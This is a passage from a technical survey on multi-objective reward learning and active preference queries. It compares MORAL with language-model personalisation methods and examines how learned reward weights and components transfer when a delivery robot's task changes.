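In the robot studies, people weighed features that designers had written in advance and described to them in plain language, such as speed and distance from an obstacle. MORAL's components have no such description. If a learned component for helping leaves out something that people notice, such as whether the robot startles the person it helps, respondents will still consider it when they answer. Because the agent has no weight for that feature, it will treat those answers as mistakes or attribute them to another component. None of the studies with people tested this.

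The methods also assume that a person's weights stay the same throughout the questions. This is reasonable for preferences such as how high a robot arm should move. With norms, the questions may change a person's mind, for example when they first see how many parcels go undelivered because the robot stops to help. Early answers count as much as later ones in the posterior, so it would settle on a mixture of the old view and the new one.

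The finding that information gain produces easy questions may not hold for norms. Suppose half of the posterior strongly favours parcels and the other half strongly favours helping, and the person is asked to compare a run full of deliveries with a run full of help. Each half predicts its own answer with 99% confidence, so the formula treats the question as easy to answer. It also rates the question as nearly ideal, worth about 0.92 bits, because the agent can't predict which answer the person will give. But a real person may find this the hardest question of all, because they can easily tell the runs apart but may have no settled view about which is better.

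If the person answering picks one of the two runs almost at random, the agent still takes the answer as strong evidence and moves from even odds to 99 to 1, so it has little reason to ask again. An option to call the runs incomparable would reveal the problem, but the people in the robot studies had to choose one.

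## Experiments with language models and several objectives

A language model's answers should be helpful, harmless and clear, but users differ in how much they value each quality. Researchers who personalise language models often follow MORAL's two steps, learning several rewards and then using a few comparisons to find one person's weights. *Spectral Souping* (2026) uses nearly the same mathematics as MORAL. Its language model maximises a weighted sum of rewards minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. MORAL's objective has the same form when it combines a task reward with one demonstrator, with the demonstrator in place of the reference model. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) also groups MORAL with language-model methods.

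### Finding one user's weights

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) concentrates on the second step. Its method, AMPLe, starts with ready-made reward components, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and a language model that takes their weights as an input, leaving only the user's weights to learn. Like MORAL, AMPLe samples from a posterior over the weights. It then asks the user the question whose two answers are closest to equally likely under that posterior.

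AMPLe differs mainly in how it uses the answer. It multiplies the probability of all weights that agree with the answer by 1 − γ, and that of all other weights by γ, a number between 0 and 0.5. In the earlier example, w is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the person prefers B to A. The first two candidates agree with this answer, so with γ = 0.2 each has a posterior probability of 44%, and 0.9 has 11%. These probabilities would be the same if every return were ten times larger, whereas the Bradley-Terry update would then almost rule out 0.9. If the person later chose A from the same pair, AMPLe would make the three candidates equally likely again.

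Oh and colleagues prove that the ordinary update can converge on the wrong weights, however many randomly chosen questions a user answers. In their example, a perfectly reliable user has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the questions compare responses that differ only on the first component, and the user always picks the one that scores higher. These answers show only that the first weight is positive. But the Bradley-Terry model gives them a higher probability when the first weight is larger, so the estimated weights move to 1 and 0. The substitute likelihood that Peschl and colleagues use for sampling avoids this bias too, because it gives an answer a probability of 1 under all weights that agree with it.

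A drawback of AMPLe's rule is that it ignores how close a choice is. If the options in two pairs differ in the same direction, but by ten times as much in one pair, AMPLe rates both pairs as equally good questions, although a person would find the pair with the larger difference much easier.

The experiments used simulated users. The table shows how often the estimated weights predicted the wrong choice between two responses. The noisy users gave a wrong answer about 10% of the time in the assistant task and over 20% of the time in the summary task.

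| Task and user | Questions | AMPLe | Random questions, AMPLe's update | Active questions, ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, reliable | 10 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Assistant, reliable | 20 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Assistant, noisy | 20 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Summaries, reliable | 10 | 1.2% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| Summaries, reliable | 20 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 25.6% |
| Summaries, noisy | 20 | 5.8% | 11.6% | 25.7% |

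For summaries with a reliable user, ten questions chosen by AMPLe left slightly less error than the 1.4% left by 100 random ones. The method in the last column is the closest to MORAL's published rule. On summaries, it did worse than random questions with the same ordinary update, which left an error of 15.7% after 20 answers. This may be because volume removal tends to pick near-ties.

Oh and colleagues report that AMPLe, with four components, converged within 20 questions for a reliable user and within 40 for one who gave about 10% wrong answers. The earlier counting argument, with steps of 0.05, gives minimums of about 13 and 24 questions. The comparison is rough because Oh and colleagues don't define convergence by a fixed precision, but it suggests that a practical method can need no more than about twice the minimum.

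However, these results were obtained under favourable conditions. The error rates in the table come from comparing responses to a single prompt, and learning was slower when each question used a new prompt. The simulated users also had exactly the kind of preferences that AMPLe assumes.

### Learning the components from many raters

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, carry out both steps. Their method, PReF, starts with a table of raters' preferences, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. It fits a few base reward functions shared by all raters, and a set of coefficients for each rater, so that the weighted sums of the base functions reproduce the table under the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions and estimates only the coefficients.

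A base function is therefore a pattern in many people's ratings, whereas each of MORAL's components describes one demonstrator. The patterns are not unique, because mixtures of the base functions can replace them and give the same predictions with adjusted coefficients. Coefficients can also be negative, which makes sense for a base function that runs from informal to formal, since some users want the opposite of others. But negative coefficients also let a user reverse any base function, which removes the protection MORAL had against a respondent who wanted broken vases.

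To choose a question, PReF finds the direction in which the user's coefficients are most uncertain, then has the language model write two responses that differ in that direction. MORAL, by contrast, depends on a suitable pair occurring in its practice runs. In simulations, 15 questions chosen PReF's way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Using more than about six base functions brought little improvement.

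Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each answered 15 comparisons, which PReF used to estimate their coefficients. They then compared 15 more pairs, each containing a standard response from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version personalised for that volunteer, without knowing that these pairs served a different purpose. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

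This is useful evidence for MORAL's second step, because real people's answers determined the weights of learned components that nobody had described to them. But the study does not show how much of the gain came from getting each person's weights right. Volunteers never saw responses personalised for somebody else, so some of the changes may have been popular with everyone. The base functions also came from language models acting as raters with assigned tastes.

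Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, which tested PReF on a dataset of simulated users with very diverse preferences. For users whose ratings had helped to train the base functions, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices correctly, compared with 90.3% for a single reward shared by everyone. For new users, PReF's accuracy was only 81.1%, while the shared reward's was 90.5%. The drop evidently came from difficulty in estimating new users' coefficients. However, the test used recorded comparisons instead of questions chosen by PReF, so it did not measure the benefit of choosing them.

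Lee and colleagues propose estimating a new user's weights from what is known about earlier users. Their method raised accuracy for new users to 95.1% on the same data. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings, it reached 61.6%, against 60.2% for the shared reward. This much smaller gain suggests that results with simulated users overstate how much personalisation helps. MORAL could still replace its uniform prior with one based on previous respondents, including any groups with similar value systems.

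### Asking about one objective at a time

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, use the answers to active queries to train the language model itself. Their method, OGC-DPO, was released in November 2026 and gives all objectives equal weight. Each query consists of a pair of responses and one objective, for example "Which of these is more harmless?" The same pair can come up again under another objective.

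OGC-DPO estimates how likely each objective is to favour the first response and compares this with the language model's current preference. A query scores highly if the two differ widely and its answer would change the model in a way that earlier answers on that objective have not. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

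Vu and colleagues tested three small language models on three datasets, with two, four and five objectives. They compared OGC-DPO with random queries and two existing active methods, ActiveDPO and APO. Reward models supplied 300 labels per round for six rounds, or 1,800 in total. The table gives the average reward for two of the datasets. Reward scales differ between datasets, so the gains are best judged against the standard deviations.

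| Objectives | Language model | Best rival | OGC-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (helpful, harmless) | Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 10.72 ± 0.06 | 1.35 |
| 2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.66 ± 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 5 (including correctness and verbosity) | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.46 | 69.55 ± 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 5 | Llama-3.2-3B | 69.44 | 69.67 ± 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 5 | Gemma-3-4B | 67.92 | 67.97 ± 0.05 | 0.05 |

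On the two-objective safety data, the gains are clear, especially for Qwen and Llama. With four objectives, the gains are between 0.10 and 0.24, and two of the three are no larger than the standard deviation. The same is true of two of the three gains with five objectives. These deviations come from repeated evaluations, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

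Random queries beat both ActiveDPO and APO on the safety data for all three models. This may be partly because Vu and colleagues count the label for each objective separately. ActiveDPO and APO needed labels on both objectives for every selected pair, so they covered 150 pairs per round, while random selection could cover up to 300. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that counting pairs instead of labels would be fairer if an annotator could judge all the objectives at once.

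### Why conflicting pairs are worth labelling

Some developers treat pairs on which the objectives disagree as noise and discard them. Vu and colleagues tested this by excluding such pairs and using the same budget for others. The average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When conflicting pairs were not excluded, they made up 50–60% of the pairs OGC-DPO selected on the safety data.

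The scoring rule explains why the method selects so many pairs on which the objectives conflict. Suppose the language model gives the first response a 60% probability of being preferred, while the estimates are 90% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness. The gaps are 30 and 40 percentage points. Because the two estimates are 70 points apart, at least one gap must be 35 points or more, whatever probability the model gives. If the objectives agree, the model can match both, and further labels would add little.

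In one conflicting pair, both responses refuse to help with a phishing website, but the first also offers guidance on collecting user data legitimately. It scores 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness, so a refusal can be far more helpful while being only modestly less harmless. Other conflicting pairs don't illustrate this, such as two nearly identical refusals with slightly different scores.

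Conflict between components matters even more when the aim is to find their weights, because comparing two options gives almost no information about the tradeoff if one is better on every component.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*. Their method discards any response that another one beats under all the weights compatible with the user's past answers, then asks the user about the strongest remaining disagreement. They criticise AMPLe because it may compare two responses that are both worse than a third. That wastes a label if the aim is to train the model to write good responses, but comparing two mediocre responses can reveal a person's weights just as well as comparing two good ones.

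With a language model playing the user, their method scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher on four tests than a rival that chose questions to gain information about the weights. The tests measured the quality of the trained model's responses, not the accuracy of the weights, so the results aren't evidence that information gain is a poor criterion for MORAL.

### How many answers, and for what

The number of answers a method needs depends mostly on what it uses them to determine. AMPLe and PReF needed about 10 to 20 answers to estimate a few weights, which is close to MORAL's 10 to 25 in the grid worlds. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports that a few dozen were enough for a similar method. OGC-DPO used 1,800 because it used the answers to change the language model itself.

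Active selection also seems less reliable for that larger task. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with one active method for DPO training and found no consistent advantage for the active method, although each round of active selection took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that random pairs work well because a language model's own responses are already varied and informative enough. This result doesn't contradict AMPLe's, since estimating three weights is a much narrower problem, but it is a reason not to assume that active queries always save labels.

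The low counts for individual users don't include the data needed to learn the base functions. PReF's simulated dataset contained 100 preferences from each of 84 users, or 8,400 in all. Collecting that much data is easier to justify when many users share the same base functions than when one person is training one robot.

### Where the likeness ends

The language models in these studies learn from raters, who can only compare existing responses, instead of from demonstrators, who can show behavior the agent has never tried.

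Most of the studies also judge single responses. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for example, assigns a reward only when the response is complete. Queries about single responses take much less computation. AMPLe can draw its next pair from a prepared pool as soon as the user answers, while MORAL's robot completes thousands of practice runs between questions. AMPLe's pool is also varied because it contains responses written under many different weights. A robot whose policy takes weights as an input could produce equally varied runs, which would ease MORAL's shortage of good comparisons.

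Experiments often use a model as the judge, which can make results look better than they are. When *Random Is Hard to Beat* used a weak reward model as the judge, some trained models won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points. Vu and colleagues used the same reward models to supply labels and to score the final responses, but they also had GPT-4o compare responses as a partial check.

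Finally, these studies usually have no separate task reward. They treat helpfulness as one of several objectives, so they do not test whether learned norms can restrain an agent that is rewarded for completing a task. *VORTEX* (2025) is an exception because it keeps a base reward for the task and has a language model write an additional reward for people's preferences. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) differs from MORAL in another way, by training a small module to set the weights for each prompt. Users then don't have to answer questions about their preferences, but they lose their direct say in the tradeoff.

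## What happens to the chosen tradeoff when the task changes

Suppose a person has answered enough questions for the delivery robot to work the way they want, and the robot then moves to another building. The old weights can fail there for three reasons. The new building may offer different combinations of parcels delivered and people helped. The learned rewards may stop rewarding the conduct that the demonstrators showed. Or the person may want something else from a robot in that building. Asking the person again helps in some of these cases, but it can't correct the learned rewards.

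### The same weights in three buildings

Assume for now that the rewards are correct, with one point for each parcel and one for each person helped, and that the person's wishes stay the same. The robot can work in three ways in each building. The pairs in this table are invented and list parcels first, then people helped.

| Building | Mostly delivers | Does both | Mostly helps | Choice with equal weights | Parcel weights that select "does both" |
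|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (7, 5) | (2, 8) | (7, 5) | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (6, 3) | (2, 8) | Tie between (10, 0) and (2, 8) | None |
| 3 | (8, 0) | (7, 5) | (3, 12) | (3, 12) | 0.636 to 0.833 |

If w is the weight on parcels and 1 − w the weight on people, the three options in building 1 score 10w, 5 + 2w and 8 − 6w. With equal weights, the scores are 5, 6 and 5, so the robot does both jobs.

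In Building 2, the only change is that the mixed run yields one fewer parcel and two fewer people. The mixed run now scores 3 + 3w, which beats (10, 0) only if w is below 0.43 and beats (2, 8) only if w is above 0.56. No weight therefore makes it the best option, although neither of the other options dominates it.

In building 1, the answers only had to place w within a wide range, so estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 would have led to identical behaviour. In building 2, the robot helps eight people per run at 0.49 and nobody at 0.51. If the person thinks of the weights as an exchange rate, this hardly matters, because the two extremes score almost the same at 0.51 (5.10 and 4.94). If they accepted the weights because they liked the mixture, both outcomes are failures.

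In building 2, the robot could alternate between the extremes, with half its runs of each kind. This would average (6, 4), which is better than the mixed run's (6, 3). But the robot would help nobody on half of the days, and the better average would not help a person stranded in a corridor on one of those days.

*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways of applying a preference when outcomes vary: scoring each run and averaging the scores, or averaging the runs' outcomes and scoring that average. The two methods agree when the preference is a weighted sum, but generally not otherwise. Suppose a person values a run at the number of parcels or twice the number of people helped, whichever is smaller. The mixed run is worth 6, and the two extreme runs are worth 0 and 2. Alternating between the extremes is therefore worth 1 if the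 person scores each run separately, but 6 if they score only the average outcome.

Building 3 is a problem for someone who wants a fixed ratio, such as seven parcels to five people. A run with that ratio is still available, but equal weights now select (3, 12) because helping has become easier and delivering harder. To get (7, 5) again, the person needs a parcel weight of at least 0.636, and none of the weights that selected it in building 1 work here.

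### Scales carried over from the old task

MORAL divides each learned reward by the average return its imitating policy earned in the old task. When the task changes, the designer has to decide whether to keep that average or compute a new one.

Suppose the policy imitating the helper helps 8 people per run in building 1 and 12 in building 3, and the designer scaled the parcel reward by the best possible delivery total, which falls from 10 to 8. The robot starts with weights that valued one parcel and one person equally in building 1. This table shows how the same weights value parcels and people in building 3.

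| Constants used in building 3 | Effective weight on one parcel, against one person | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both from building 1 | 0.50 | (3, 12) |
| New constant for helping only | 0.60 | (3, 12) |
| New constants for both | 0.65 | (7, 5) |

Keeping the old constants preserves the exchange rate between a parcel and a person, while using new ones preserves the value of a full day's work by each specialist. Whoever chose the tradeoff could have meant either. In this example, that seemingly minor choice determines whether the robot helps 5 people or 12.

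### Correct rewards in changing environments

So far, the robot has always found the best ways of working in each building, but real agents often don't. *On Generalization Across Environments* measures the shortfall with a benchmark of six simulated domains, all with hand-written reward vectors. During training, settings such as the friction of the floor or the layout of a grid change after every run. The tests use a fixed set of environments, chosen where possible from the extremes of those settings.

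The score compares the range of tradeoffs an agent can offer in a test environment with the best range known for that environment, which usually comes from specialists trained there. A score of 1 means the agent covers the whole range. The study ran eight multi-objective algorithms, with five training runs for each algorithm in each domain it suited.

| Domain | Score of the best algorithm |
|---|---|
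| Landing a spacecraft | 0.66 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Running robot | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

On the lava grid, a specialist took the best route, while the best generalist wandered and crossed the goals by chance. In Super Mario Bros., the algorithms scored close to zero on a stage left out of training, even though it looked like a combination of stages they had practised on. These agents had correct rewards and experience of many environments. A MORAL robot trained in one building has neither advantage, so if it helps fewer people after moving to another, the cause may be poor navigation rather than wrong weights.

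Some of the algorithms keep an archive of the best policies found so far and discard any policy that another one dominates. When environments vary in difficulty, policies that earned high returns in easy environments push out policies that were the best available in hard ones, so the archive holds few good tradeoffs for the hard environments.

The hopping robot also shows that the best weights can depend on the environment. The usual single reward for this robot combines forward speed, a small term for effort and a bonus for staying upright. Several multi-objective agents earned more of this reward than an agent trained on it directly. One of them did best with extra weight on speed under normal conditions, with a balance of speed and body height on a slippery floor, and with an emphasis on height and low effort in the hardest environment. The single-reward agent used one gait everywhere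 and fell in difficult conditions.

The paper infers that there may be no single reward formula that works well across all environments. This holds for current training, but an agent that perfectly maximised the usual reward in each environment would do at least as well on that reward as an agent with other weights. The result is better evidence that weights that correctly reflect a person's preferences can be a poor training signal. A designer might therefore need different training weights in a new building even if the person's preferences are the same.

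The benchmark doesn't test whether a person would still like their chosen tradeoff after the task changes. For agents that take weights as an input, success means finding the policy with the highest average utility across environments for each set of weights, so the weights are treated as fixed. This suits a person who would trade one objective for another at a fixed rate, but not one who wants to keep the outcomes in a fixed ratio.

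### Learned rewards that fail in retraining

A second kind of failure arises because MORAL's reward components come from neural networks trained against an imitating policy. Peschl and colleagues report that training a new policy from scratch on these rewards lowered performance, and they conclude that the rewards are entangled with the situations the imitating policy visited. Performance fell even though the task had not changed, and MORAL's second stage also trains a new policy from scratch.

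Gleave and Habryka (2018) had already found, in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that training a new policy on an adversarially learned reward failed from most random starting points, even when the policy trained alongside the reward did well. One reason is that the discriminator only has to detect the mistakes that the current policy makes. Once the imitating policy has stopped driving into walls, for example, nothing keeps the reward for driving into walls low. A new policy starts out making all the beginner's mistakes and may be rewarded for some of them.

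Gleave and Habryka tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on a task where a car had to reach a flag on one of two hills and avoid a decoy on the other. The method worked when the right flag was always on the same side. When the side changed from run to run, it could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations. They infer that the method performs poorly when good behaviour takes several distinct forms. Many norms are like this, since a helper goes left or right depending on where the person in need is. But the difficulty does not always arise, since the imitating policies in Peschl's gridworlds worked even though people were placed at random.

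Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, confirmed the retraining failure on simulated walking robots with a closely related method. They learned rewards from 100 expert runs and then trained new policies on them in the same environment. A four-legged robot ended up with a negative true return, and the other robots stopped improving well short of the expert. Three changes made retraining much more successful:

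- The discriminator trains on runs from all past policies, so it doesn't forget old mistakes.
- The reward is the average of five discriminators, each trained with its own policy, which gives useful feedback in more situations.
- The imitating policy occasionally restarts from scratch, so the discriminator keeps seeing beginners.

They then tested the rewards under new conditions. In one test, 5% of the robot's actions were random. In a harder one, they changed the limb lengths and joint ranges, using ten variants of each robot. Policies retrained on the improved rewards beat copied behaviour in both tests. Adding a shaping term, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, improved the results further. The search for this term used 300 generations of 64 candidates, or 19,200 partial training runs, which is only practical in a fast simulator.

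Learning the components from comparisons, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, would not avoid the problem. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from simulated preferences, froze them and used them to train new policies. For a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With longer training, the original policy did better but the new ones did worse. The likely cause is that a skilled policy produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons don't train the reward to distinguish a new policy's bad runs from mediocre ones.

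Another experiment, in a small world with two rooms, compared a single learned reward with the average of five. The single reward sometimes gave high values to places that the comparisons hardly covered, and many retrained agents went there and earned almost nothing. With the average of five, every retrained agent did at least as well as the original.

*EvIL* and McKinney et al. both found that averaging several rewards helps, so it is a sensible first change to MORAL. Learning each component would then take about five times as much computation if each discriminator needs its own imitating policy.

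*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a method that corrects a flawed reward with feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the correction. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the correction. This is hard to do when the task changes, because a new task, such as a new building, may take longer to learn.

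### Learning rewards that transfer

A reward can produce the right behaviour after retraining in the old building and still fail in a new one. Suppose the helper's recordings come from a building where people in need are always to the left of a junction. A reward for turning left at the junction explains these recordings just as well as a reward for helping people. If the people in the next building are on the right, the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour.

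*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the standard definition of a disentangled reward, which is what we want to learn. A learned reward is disentangled, relative to the true reward and a set of environments, if both rewards have the same optimal policy in every environment in the set. Fu and colleagues recommend rewards that depend only on the state. Such rewards can't favor turning left as such, and they can't express norms about how the robot acts unless the state records things like its speed.

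Demonstrations from several environments can also remove the ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies experts who all maximise the same reward in environments that respond differently to their actions. It examines when the learned reward will be good to within a margin ε in every environment in a given set. Two environments can be enough if they differ in the right way. For the helper, a second building with people on the right would be enough.

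Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to choose those environments. They model the reward as a weighted sum of known features with unknown coefficients. Demonstrations in an environment give information about a combination of coefficients only if changing that combination would alter the expert's behaviour there. The algorithm first collects demonstrations from every available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that would give the most information about the combinations that are still most uncertain.

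After N recorded runs, the loss in any environment P is at most of the order of

d\* × d / N + b(P) × B²

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent combinations that the available environments can reveal, d\* is a similar number that also reflects how much the expert's runs vary, and B is a limit on the size of the coefficients. The first term shrinks as recordings accumulate, and it doesn't depend on how many environments there are to choose from. The term b(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on combinations that none of the available environments reveal. More recordings don't reduce it, so the only remedy is to add a different kind of environment.

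Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 unseen random environments after 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, for two types of training set. In one, the ten environments differ from each other to a similar degree. In the other, some are nearly alike and some are very unusual.

| Source of the demonstrations and what the agent learns | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
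|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen actively from the start, reward | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Environments chosen actively after a first phase, reward | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn, reward | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment, reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One environment, copied actions | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The last two rows suggest that MORAL's rewards may transfer poorly, because it learns each one in a single kind of environment. The reward learned in a single environment did worse than copied actions, though people usually expect rewards to transfer better. Variety in the environments mattered most, and active choice clearly helped only when the environments differed unevenly.

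In a second test, with 100 random mazes, the algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations when it actively chose the mazes from the start as it did with 100 when it took them in turn. When choosing, it often picked mazes whose goals were unreachable. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is more valuable than another.

For norms, this suggests recording the helper and the cleaner in a few deliberately different buildings, including some where their usual habits don't work. The evidence comes from small worlds with simulated experts and simple rewards. The guarantee is for an agent that maximises one learned reward, so it doesn't directly apply to a weighted sum of several.

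### Priorities that depend on the situation

Even with perfect rewards, the person may want a different tradeoff in a different place. Someone who accepts a robot helping one person for every two parcels it delivers in an office might want a robot in a hospital to stop for everybody. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that values depend on context and change over time, but their model gives each group a single set of weights for all situations.

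If the weights depend on the situation, a questionnaire that mixes situations gives a misleading answer. Suppose a person puts 80% of the weight on helping during an evacuation and 40% otherwise, and half of the questions are about evacuations. A single set of weights fitted to all the answers would put between 40% and 80% on helping, which is too low for an evacuation and too high otherwise.

*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) builds the effect of context into the features. In its simulations, a robot carries a cup or a block, and the fullness of the cup or the weight of the block changes how much the other features matter. The experiments test whether these calibrated features can be reused for new rewards. If this works for norms, a designer could learn once how an evacuation raises the importance of helping and apply that to many people, each of whom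 would answer questions only about their general priorities. The experiments used simulated human answers, and people may not agree on how much an evacuation should change.

A more direct approach is to keep separate weights for each kind of situation and ask about each one. With four kinds and 25 questions for each, the person would have to answer 100 questions. The robot must also recognise which kind of situation it is in, and if it got this wrong, it would apply the wrong priorities with full confidence. Kinds of situation that the questions didn't cover would still have no weights of their own.

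It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the person's priorities or the available outcomes have changed. In building 3, someone who wants a fixed ratio will ask for more weight on parcels, which looks as if they now care less about helping. One way to tell is to repeat a question from building 1 with the same two runs. A person whose priorities are unchanged should give the same answer, apart from occasional mistakes.

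### Choosing questions with the new task in mind

If the designer knows in advance where the robot will go, the questions can prepare for it. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, criticise information gain because it tries to pin down every weight equally well, including weights that make no difference to the robot's later work. They instead choose the question that achieves

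max E_q[ E_{w, w′}[ f(w, w′) ] ]

where q is the possible answer, w and w′ are two weight vectors drawn independently from the posterior after that answer, and f measures how well they agree about the new task. A good question leaves only candidates that would lead to similar conduct there.

For the buildings in the first table, suppose that parcel weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, and let f be 1 if two candidate weights lead to the same way of working and 0 if they don't. In building 1, both weights lead to (7, 5), so they already agree and no question is worth asking. In building 2, the lower weight leads to (2, 8) and the higher one to (10, 0), so two weights drawn at random agree half the time. Asking for a choice between four more parcels and four more people helped would shift the probabilities to 69% and 31%, which raises the expected agreement to 57%. The information gain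 from this question is about 0.11 bits in both buildings.

Ellis and colleagues ran three experiments with simulated respondents, whose answers matched their true preferences about 95% of the time:

| Experiment | Where the questions came from | Where the reward had to work |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Runs with 15 randomly distributed features | Runs in which ten of the features have a different distribution |
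| Robot that feeds a patient | One model of robot arm | Another manufacturer's arm |
| Judging written comments | An online forum about pets' health | An online forum about philosophy |

In all three, rewards learned with the new criterion agreed better with the true reward in the new setting than rewards learned by information gain, with reported improvements of up to 85%.

This is the most direct evidence that query selection can take a change of task into account. But the measures of success compare reward functions, and no robot was trained on the resulting reward. The designers also wrote the features or the form of the reward by hand, so these kept their meaning in the new setting. With MORAL's learned components, the criterion would predict the robot's behavior in the new building from rewards that might fail there, so it could select the wrong questions. The criterion also needs sample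 runs from the new task, which a designer may not have before the robot moves.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies changes the task after learning norms from demonstrators and setting their weights with queries, and it is unclear whether anyone has. MORAL coped with new layouts, since the delivery world placed people, tiles and vases at random in every run. But the grid size, number of objects and time limit stayed the same, so the available tradeoffs barely changed. Yang and colleagues argue that Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning can serve preferences that no demonstrator had, but this involves changing the weights for the same task and doesn't cover reusing them when the task changes.

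A useful experiment would change the delivery world, for instance by moving the parcels further apart, and compare four robots:

1. One with hand-written rewards for every norm and the old weights.
2. One with the learned rewards and the old weights.
3. One with the learned rewards and weights from new questions.
4. One with rewards and weights both learned in the new world.

If the robot with hand-written rewards misses the person's target, the available outcomes have changed too much for the old weights. A gap between the first two robots would suggest a problem with the learned rewards, and a gap between the second and third would measure how much new questions help. Any gap between the third and fourth would come from reusing old rewards. With simulated respondents, the researchers could also keep the preferences fixed or change them deliberately.

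### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask the person for their preferences again, which would take another 25 answers in the delivery world. The robot has to train for the new task anyway, so the extra effort is mainly the person's time. The robot can keep the old reward components, so it doesn't need new demonstrations. But new weights can't produce the mixed run in building 2 or fix a component that rewards turning left.

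To reduce the number of questions, the robot can use the old posterior as the prior for the new task. This works well if the person's exchange rate is unchanged but can slow learning if it has changed. Suppose the old answers leave a 90% probability on a parcel weight of 0.5 and 10% on 0.7, but 0.7 is the correct weight for the person in the new building. Each question offers a choice between five more parcels and five more people helped, and the person picks the parcels every time.

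| Starting belief in 0.7 | How the designer sets it | Answers needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Discards the old answers | 4 |
| 25% | Softens the old posterior by taking square roots and rescaling | 6 |
| 10% | Keeps the old posterior | 8 |

Softening is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how much has changed. If the designer also recomputes the normalising constants, they need to convert the old weights first. For example, if the constant for helping rises from 8 to 12, the weight on helping must rise by half to keep the same exchange rate.

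A person who cares more about the outcome than the exchange rate could state a threshold. The rule "help at least three people in every run, then deliver as many parcels as possible" selects (7, 5) in building 1, (6, 3) in building 2 and (7, 5) in building 3. This rule gives a mixture of work in all three buildings, which no fixed weights can do.

A threshold can apply to every run or only to the average. If the robot only has to help three people per run on average, it can deliver more parcels in building 2 by mostly delivering on five days out of eight and mostly helping on the other three. That averages seven parcels and three people, one parcel more than the mixed run, but on most days nobody gets help. A threshold that applies to every run can be impossible to meet, for example when only two people need help, so the rule has to cover that case. It also requires the robot to keep count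 of the people it has helped during a run, because whether the next person or the next parcel matters more depends on that number.

A stated ratio adapts automatically to a building where everything takes longer, but it can make the robot waste time. If only one person needs help and the target is seven parcels to five people, delivering more than one or two parcels moves the robot away from the target. The simulated respondent in the delivery experiments had the same flaw. A rule that limits the ratio only while people are still waiting for help would avoid the waste but would require more specification by hand.

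Thresholds and ratios, like the hard bounds in Active-MoSH, only work for quantities that a person can count. If a norm exists only as a learned reward, the person has to watch the robot in the new building and compare its runs again.
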